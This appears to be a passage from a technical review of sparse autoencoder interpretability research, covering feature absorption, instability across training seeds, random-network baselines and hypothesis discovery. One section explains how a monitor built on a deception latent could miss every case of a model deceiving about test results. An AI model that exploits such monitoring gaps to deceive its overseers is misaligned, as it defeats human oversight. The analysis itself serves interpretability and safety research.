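First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then compared how well the probe and the latent with the most similar encoder direction detected that letter. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

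One latent in an early layer seemed to stand for "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and fired on most words beginning with S. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants fired.

The "short" latent carried the missing information. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the activations as the main latent did. Switching this latent off reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other. After the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, switching it off made little difference. The model was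 therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" latent.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is by taking the words that the probe classified correctly and calculating the share on which no first-letter latent fired and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, dominated the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they had trained on two other small models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several latents or the main first-letter latent still fires weakly. The measurement also stops at layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

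### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose 100 tokens carry a general concept, and 20 of them also carry a specific one. Let the concepts have directions $g$ and $s$, at right angles and of length 1, so that 80 tokens have the activations $g$ and 20 have $g+s$. An SAE with a separate latent for each concept needs one active latent on the first 80 tokens and two on the other 20. An SAE with absorption has a latent for $g$ that stays off whenever $s$ is present, and a second latent that stands for $g+s$. It never needs more than one:

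$$\text{separate: } 80+2\times 20=120 \qquad\qquad \text{absorbed: } 80+20=100$$

Both versions rebuild every token exactly, so training prefers the one with fewer activations.

The usual L1 penalty adds up activation strengths instead of counting activations, but it is also lower with absorption. Decoder directions have length 1, so the second latent needs a strength of $\sqrt2$ to rebuild $g+s$. The total is then $80+20\sqrt2\approx108$, compared with 120 without absorption. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places on those 20 tokens for another concept.

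The encoder can easily keep the general latent inactive when the specific concept is present. If the latent measures the activations along $g-s$, its value is 1 for $g$ and 0 for $g+s$. Its decoder direction is still $g$, so from the decoder alone it looks like a perfect latent for the general concept.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs on artificial activations with four concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one concept appeared only alongside another, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific concept's latent. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss for such pairs. The SAE had a latent for every concept and 100 million training examples, so a shortage of latents or data can't explain the result. This is a problem for the argument from scale because pairs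 like this, such as "dog" and "animal", are very common.

The same incentive can merge independent concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and activate only "blue square". The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no latent for blue.

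### Whether there is a right set of latents

The example of coloured shapes comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By "canonical" they meant a unique, complete set of units that can't be divided further. Many people had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2, 657, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an SAE half the size.

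Defenders of scale would expect small SAEs to be incomplete, but latents that combine several concepts are harder for them to explain because they are a particular problem in large SAEs. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split each direction into about four parts on average. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of them and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

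However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in those directions. Some of the rest could be specific to Einstein, in which case the parts don't fully account for the latent. The study also covered only two small models and no very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advised trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

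### Training again with another seed

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different latents, because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, then paired their latents to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.) For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

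The version Paulo and Belrose published in 2026 gives 42% for a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. They trained nine SAEs on that model, and about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Agreement rose with longer training but fell with more latents and with a higher $k$. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1 SAEs had found over 90% of latents shared. The problem is therefore worse for the larger and newer SAEs that people had hoped would succeed.

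Latents that appeared in only one run had worse descriptions on average, but some were quite clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. So anyone who trains a single SAE will probably miss some interpretable latents that would appear in another run.

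Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable latents affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fired. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

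Together, the unstable latents from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they were not just noise. The runs seem to have learned different sets of directions for the same region, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and built a new SAE from them. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

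This makes the instability less alarming for anyone who wants to know what a model does most of the time. It is less reassuring about rare concepts, which count for little in an average over ordinary text. The choice of axes also still matters to someone who intervenes on a latent. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that if a concept's direction varies from run to run, the same change to the concept will alter the activations differently. They want methods with a mathematical guarantee of uniqueness.

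### Nesting the latents

The best-known repair for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda proposed the version with nested dictionaries in 2025. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to rebuild the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set:

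$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the sum runs over the chosen group sizes. The SAE still has to keep the number of active latents low.

The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the general latent is in the first group and the specific one is not. Without absorption, the first group reconstructs $g$ on all 100 tokens and misses $s$ on 20 of them, so the total squared error is 20. With absorption, the general latent is off on those 20 tokens, so the group misses $g+s$, which has a squared length of 2, and the total rises to 40. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents, but it now increases the reconstruction error.

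The design has a drawback. With the same numbers, the first group's error would be even lower, at about 15, if its only latent pointed slightly towards $s$, along $g+0.24s$. Reducing the first group's error therefore pulls general latents towards the specific concepts that often accompany them, while reducing the larger groups' errors pulls them back.

The design has helped in practice. Smith and colleagues singled it out as a reason for optimism and credited it with "substantial strides" on absorption. It also did better in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, though its reconstruction was slightly worse.

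Matryoshka SAEs do not remove absorption entirely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six SAE designs on the activations of image models. Matryoshka designs kept general latents active more consistently when specific ones fired. But a "soft" form of absorption remained, in which the general latent fires more weakly as the specific one fires more strongly. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the general latent exceeds some threshold could still miss those cases. The version with nested dictionaries also learned mostly abstract concepts, with no clear step from general to specific. Another version, which nests the number of active latents instead, did better and was the only design to produce hierarchies with much depth. In one hierarchy, a latent for "pool" branched into swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards.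 It is not clear how far these results apply to text.

### Better encoders and atomic concepts

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute the instability of latents partly to the encoder, which has to choose the active latents in a single step. They replaced the encoder with the kind of slower search that Barin-Pacela and colleagues had used, which had worked poorly when there were many concepts. Choi and colleagues added a step that corrects the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, and another that discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

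On artificial data, the method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including ones where ordinary SAEs failed badly. On real vision and language models, the directions it found were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, and the activity of its latents was 35.9% more consistent. This is solid progress on repeatability, but the artificial concepts appeared independently of one another, so the data contained none of the pairs of general and specific concepts that cause absorption.

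Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most ambitious reply, that true units may exist after all and SAEs of the right size and sparsity can find them. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ concepts from a fixed list. If enough combinations of concepts occur, they prove, no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer active concepts, and a shorter list would sometimes need at least twice as many. They also prove that an SAE with $m$ latents and suitable sparsity will recover a concept if it is common enough:

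$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $C$ is a constant, and the sum is the total frequency of all concepts except the $m$ most common. On this theory, a larger SAE keeps the common concepts that a smaller one found and adds rarer ones.

The theory allows small SAEs to vary but predicts that many of their latents will reappear in every larger SAE. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for directions found by an older statistical method.

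The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting will return in larger SAEs, and some did. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on most inputs beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best remaining latent still fired on all inputs beginning with "ah" but only 24% of those beginning with "ab". With 131,072, a single latent again fired on at least 93% of inputs in each of the four groups Peng and colleagues examined. The dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when they allowed more latents to be active in the smaller SAEs, so they suspect that splitting comes mainly from forcing SAEs to be too sparse.

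If they are right, absorption depends on an SAE's settings and is not a permanent flaw. Chanin and colleagues had also found less of it in SAEs with a higher L0, though they doubted that changing the sparsity or size would solve the problem. But Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents reduced agreement between seeds, and Huang and colleagues found that it made rare latents less reliable. Embedding models are also an easier case in one respect, because they produce a single summary of a text rather than activations for every token at every layer. Peng and colleagues say the natural next test is on activations inside language models.

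### Useful groups without true ones

The other reply is to stop claiming that latents are the model's true units. DeepMind's Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who made the comparison with clustering algorithms that Marks accepted, did not expect SAEs to discover the directions a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose also recommend thinking of an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

On this view the seed results are unsurprising, because two different decompositions can both be useful. Rajamanoharan thought SAEs could still suggest hypotheses about why a model behaves as it does, but he wasn't sure they did this better than methods that need only the model's outputs, or methods that avoid the large upfront cost of training an SAE. He also liked Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders, partly because Anthropic accepted that people would sometimes have to adjust the decomposition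 by hand.

Even a latent with all the faults described above can suggest a hypothesis to test. If it leads someone to suspect that a model is hiding something, they can check by experiment, and it doesn't matter whether another training run would have produced the same latent. The faults are a much bigger problem for safety arguments that rest on the absence of something. These include enumerative safety and the more modest claim that a model is not deceiving anyone because its deception latent is inactive.

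Suppose the general concept in the earlier example is deception, and the specific one is deception about test results. The deception latent fires on 80 of the 100 cases. Every text that activates it is a real example, so its description is accurate, and someone who reads those texts will find nothing wrong. But the 20 cases it misses are all the deceptions about test results, so a monitor that relies on this latent would miss that entire category. Finding the missed cases requires labelled examples of deception, and anyone who has those could train a linear probe.

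A partial workaround is to measure the activations along the general latent's decoder direction, which is still $g$. This gives 1 for both $g$ and $g+s$. An SAE could therefore supply a probe for deception without labels, provided the user relies on this measurement and ignores whether the latent fires. But this brings back the interference from other concepts that the encoder was supposed to filter out.

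Training more SAEs with different seeds would not complete the list either. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one run fell only slowly as they added runs, and the trend suggested that some would never be matched. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that many of these latents are new axes for a familiar region, not new concepts, but a safety argument would have to show that this is true of the dangerous ones. Even the theory of atomic concepts helps only a little here, because it guarantees that common concepts are recovered first, and a dangerous concept may be rare in the training text.

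Most of these problems don't undermine Marks's position, since he never relied on a complete account of a model. But in the settings he cares about most, nobody can collect the data needed to measure how many cases the relevant latent misses. A monitor that catches 80 cases out of 100 may still be worth running alongside others, but if it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

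## Whether latents reflect the model at all

Activations depend on the input text as well as the model, so the groups an SAE finds in them may not reveal anything about the model. Even someone who treats SAEs only as a way of grouping activations usually assumes that the groups do. A latent that fires on legal documents might exist because the model has learned a concept of law, or because legal documents share so many words that any network processing them would produce similar activations. In the second case, people could interpret the latent easily and still learn nothing about the model from it.

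Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* draws a related distinction between features of the activations, which account for statistical patterns in them, and features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. The two can differ even in a well-trained model. Suppose a model stores temperature and humidity as two numbers and uses only those numbers to continue a weather report. If most reports describe monsoons, desert heat or freezing fog, the activations form three clusters, and an SAE may learn a latent for each. Labeling the latents with these three kinds of weather would be accurate, but the model would not use those categories in its computations.

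### SAEs trained on random networks

One way to find out how much the text contributes is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made copies of the models and replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In other copies, they randomized everything except the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). They also tested the models' saved weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that its activations carried no information about the text.

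For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated each latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in small models, where random versions scored lower. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

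Some commentators compared the result to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Heap and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion, and explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its current title refers only to the scores.

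### Why random networks produce readable latents

A random network can preserve structure that was already in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few concept directions $d_i$ with strengths $z_i$, most of them zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=W\sum_i z_i d_i=\sum_i z_i\,(Wd_i)$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same. An SAE trained on the output could learn the new directions, and its latents would be just as readable as before, even though $W$ has learned nothing.

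Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random nonlinear network. The data's structure was still visible in the outputs. But the outputs also looked fairly sparse when the inputs were pure noise, which suggests that random networks can create apparent structure as well as preserve it. Latents from preserved structure at least describe the text, while those from created structure describe neither the text nor anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more in random language models.

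Defenders replied that the wrong latents were getting high scores. In a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter pointed out that many latents from random networks fire on a single token. "Fires on this token" is the easiest description to write and to check, so these latents raise the average score. In a post quoted in the same discussion, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's paper on SAEs, blamed the evaluation methods and said he would "strongly bet" that latents from random networks were of much lower quality.

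Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many latents that fired on a single token. Others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of code or LaTeX, and they could not find sensible descriptions for these.

Heap and colleagues' own data support the reply. They measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally smaller and did not grow in the same way. This measure of abstractness is rough, since a latent can fire on many tokens without representing anything abstract, but it distinguishes trained models from random ones.

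Trained and random models also differ in how reproducible their SAE latents are. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on an ordinary GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Many latents reappeared across runs in the trained model, but few did in the random one, even though its SAEs could still get high auto-interpretation scores. Training a language model therefore changes what SAEs find in it, even when auto-interpretation scores don't reflect the change. This rules out the broadest reading of the dead-salmon comparison, but the latents for monsoons and deserts could also reappear in every run.

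### Randomising the SAE instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. They wanted to know how much of an SAE's performance depends on learning the right directions. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
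- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the decoder and the thresholds for firing can learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each latent. Fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90 on this test and soft-frozen ones 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

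For sparse probing, the researchers used the single best latent for each concept. For causal editing, they tried to change one fact about a subject and leave the rest alone. For example, they might copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that selects latents across a batch of tokens.

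| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues said that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline came that close on both.

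The researchers made 30 comparisons on each measure, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Some of those wins were easy because a few baselines had clearly failed to train. But each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the SAE and the baseline performed equally well.

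The editing results outside layer 12 of Gemma provide little evidence either way, because neither the trained SAEs nor the baselines did much better than leaving the model alone. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would preserve all the other facts but fail to alter the target one. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52.

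### How random the baselines were

The two decoder baselines could learn more than their names suggest, because their encoders were free to learn and the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. Auto-interpretation and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, which is why Chanin could shuffle an SAE's decoder without affecting its probing score. The frozen-encoder baseline is therefore the stricter test for these measures. It did clearly worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

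The soft-frozen decoder could learn a good deal as well. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $t$ is any useful direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

$$0.8\,r+0.6\,t$$

This still has a similarity of 0.8 with $r$ but now has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance that any latent could reach a given true direction was below $10^{-315}$. Their calculation requires the latent to line up with the direction completely, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

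With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a new direction, probing accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. So most of the performance does not depend on the looser limit, and the central complaint about the scores holds up.

The experiment also can't show that latents describe the text instead of the model. All the baselines use activations from a trained model, so even a random encoder direction could pick up something the model had learned. The baselines cast doubt on whether an SAE's particular directions are special. Heap and colleagues' experiment with random networks is the more direct test of whether latents depend on what the model learned.

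### Good reconstruction of the wrong concepts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true concept directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts active at a time, and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, while explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only three concepts.

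In a more realistic version, some concepts were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common concepts.

This test is demanding because the data had only about as many dimensions as recovery needs. By a rough rule from the theory of sparse signals, recovering $K$ active concepts out of $N$ takes around $K\ln(N/K)$ dimensions, which here is $20\ln 160\approx 101$. TopK's success with equally common concepts shows that the problem was still solvable, but the other designs failed, and their reconstruction scores gave little sign of it. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma's activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

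### Whether the scores are to blame

Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Chanin's audit gives independent reasons to distrust their scores. After running the same tests repeatedly on one SAE, he estimated that single runs of the one-latent probing test can't reliably distinguish scores less than 0.035 apart. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and the best baseline on that test was 0.03. They had also used the older version of the test, with five groups of concepts, rather than the 113-dataset version that Chanin found most reliable.

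Auto-interpretation and causal editing are harder to validate. Chanin could not check either against known concepts, because his artificial data contained no language for a model to describe and no facts to edit.

Blaming the scores, though, also weakens the original case for SAEs, which rested partly on high auto-interpretation scores. If SAEs trained on a random network can also get high scores, those scores are weak evidence that SAEs find what a model has learned. Comparisons with other methods on the same model, such as Cunningham and colleagues' finding that latents scored better than neurons, are less affected. They show that SAEs produce more readable units, but they don't show where those units come from.

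### What interventions add

Defenders can also point to steering experiments, which change a latent and observe the model's behaviour. Steering can't make a network with random weights write coherently about the Golden Gate Bridge, because such a network produces nonsense whatever is done to it. When steering works, the later layers must have learned to respond to the latent's direction. Circuit studies, which trace how units affect one another, rely on the same kind of evidence.

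But such experiments need controls. Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge about biology from two models, and in one of them random directions worked as well as the latents' directions.

Even a well-controlled steering success would not settle the weather example. Amplifying the desert latent would raise the stored temperature and lower the humidity, and the model would write about hot, dry weather. The label would have predicted the effect correctly, although the model has only the two numbers and no concept of a desert. Successful steering shows that a direction carries information the model uses, but showing that the model uses the concept in the label requires ruling out other ways of dividing up the same information. One could, for instance, change temperature and humidity separately and check whether those two effects account for everything the desert latent does.

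### Uses that don't depend on the answer

Some uses of SAEs don't require latents to reflect the model's own concepts. Someone who wants to describe a collection of documents only needs latents that pick out real patterns in the text. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses latents to explain predictions about clinical trials, tested them against random units. The SAE had latents that detected 58 expert-labelled attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with 19 for the same number of random units and 5 for ordinary neurons. On one prediction task, 25% of the latents passed a demanding test of their descriptions, compared with 4% of the random units. These random units were easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines because nothing in them was trained, not even their firing thresholds.

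A latent that reliably fires on the right texts is useful for monitoring a known topic, whether or not it reflects the model. Latents can also suggest hypotheses about the model without reflecting it, provided that someone tests the hypotheses in another way.

Latents that describe only the text would be a bigger problem for the use Marks cares about most, which is telling a model that estimates the truth from one that predicts what people will believe. Both models could give the same answers to the same texts, so these latents would look the same in both. Enumerative safety has the same problem, because listing the patterns in a model's input doesn't identify the concepts that determine what it does.

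## The argument from discovering unknown concepts

A latent can miss cases, or describe the text instead of the model, and still be useful if it only has to suggest an idea that someone will then test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) based a general defence of SAEs on this point in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, first published in June 2025 under another title. They argue that SAEs have lost to other methods on tasks where the concept is an input, which the researcher names and then asks a method to detect, steer towards or remove. They say SAEs have won on tasks where the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method has to output the concept that answers it.

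The argument has five premises:

1. The tests in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines, on detection, steering and unlearning, all start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen.
2. The winning baselines depend on that choice. Nobody can label examples for a probe, or write a prompt, for a concept that nobody has named.
3. An SAE doesn't depend on it. Training produces a list of concepts that is short enough to search and precise enough to be worth searching, and the researcher keeps the ones that meet some criterion.
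4. A wrong suggestion does little harm, because later checking can catch it. Once a concept has a name, one can label the data for it directly and stop using the latent.
5. SAEs have done well at tasks of this kind.

Peng and colleagues conclude that failures on known concepts are little reason to give up on SAEs for discovery.

The 2025 title advised using SAEs for unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". The 2026 title drops the second half, and the text now says that SAEs may also have potential with known concepts, citing Arad and colleagues' steering results among others. The new version adds more examples and a section on opposing views, including the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. It also defines a concept as "unknown" if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, surprise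 is a familiar concept, and the discovery is that it predicts clicks. This definition makes the position easier to defend, but it also means that SAEs compete with more methods, because a language model can list familiar concepts too.

### HypotheSAEs

The main evidence comes from the same five researchers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that searches a collection of texts for concepts that predict some outcome. It starts from embeddings of whole texts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts.

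Movva and colleagues trained small TopK SAEs, with roughly a thousand latents, on embeddings from an OpenAI model. They then fitted a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave exactly 20 in use. For each of the 20, they gave GPT-4o ten texts that activated the latent strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and had it describe what set the first group apart. They did this three times and kept the description that best predicted the latent's activity on further texts. Finally, they had GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts fitted each description. This last step tests the description itself, so the latent's own activity can't make up for a misleading description.

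Movva and colleagues also proved a bound on how much a description can lose. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent fires and 0 otherwise, let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text fits the description, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The separation score

$$S(Z)=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

measures how far the average outcome differs between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't. The score for the description is then close to the score for the latent:

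$$\big|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)\big|\;\le\;\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision and recall measure how well the description and the latent agree, in each direction. Suppose a latent fires on 10% of headlines, and those headlines beat a rival headline 65% of the time, compared with 45% for the rest, so its score is 0.20. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so the described concept must have a score of at least 0.09. If they are both 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.22 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The descriptions in the experiments agreed with their latents with an average F1 of 0.84, and 14 of the 15 effects found in headlines were no larger than 0.16, so the theorem alone probably guarantees little, and the evidence has to come from the test on held-out texts.

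The first of the three real datasets contained pairs of headlines for the same article, which the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random. The second contained Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third contained speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007 with the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. A single regression on the held-out texts then tested all 20 together, which penalizes hypotheses that repeat one another. A hypothesis counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0025.

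There were three rival methods. BERTopic groups embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses.

| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total (of 60) | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
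| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Among the significant findings, headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. Three researchers rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. Most of the researchers found 23 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs both helpful and interpretable, compared with seven from BERTopic, the next best method.

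The comparison wasn't entirely even. HypoGeniC used its default model, GPT-4o-mini, to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o. NLParam and HypoGeniC also learned from at most 20,000 texts, to limit costs, although 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews were available. This limit didn't affect the headline dataset, where HypotheSAEs had its largest lead.

At the request of reviewers, Movva and colleagues added an experiment that isolates the SAE's contribution. They replaced only the SAE, using either the raw embedding, a compressed version of it, or a layer of 20 neurons trained to predict the outcome. The best replacement produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with 45 for the SAE. Descriptions also fitted the replacements less well, with an F1 of 0.64 at best, and tended to be generic. This experiment is the paper's best evidence for SAEs in particular.

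The hypotheses also added to earlier research. Economists had already published lists of 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Of the 100 hypotheses about the speeches that Movva and colleagues generated with their method, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant when they controlled for the phrases. For example, the economists listed "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, but the list couldn't show whether the speakers supported or opposed the companies. The matching hypothesis was that Democrats criticize the oil industry.

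### Comparing datasets and models

Others have used SAEs to find out how two collections of text differ. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents, and recorded which latents fired anywhere in each document. To compare collections, they looked for latents that fired in a much larger share of the documents in one than in the others. (Two of the researchers, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, had helped write the DeepMind post announcing that the team was cutting back on SAEs.)

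They applied this to the answers that Grok-4 and nine other leading models of the time gave to 1,000 chat prompts. A language model turned the most distinctive latents into at most ten hypotheses, and a second model checked every answer against them. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. OpenAI's models weighed trade-offs in more of their answers with each generation from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.

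For comparison, Jiang and colleagues showed a language model pairs of answers to the same prompt, asked it for differences, and then combined its suggestions. The differences found with the SAE were larger on average, and using the language model alone cost two to eight times as much. The SAE method is cheaper partly because answers that an SAE has processed once can be reused in any number of comparisons. The language model tended to name broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning", while the SAE tended to pick out specific habits such as asking a clarifying question, which are probably easier for a judge to verify.

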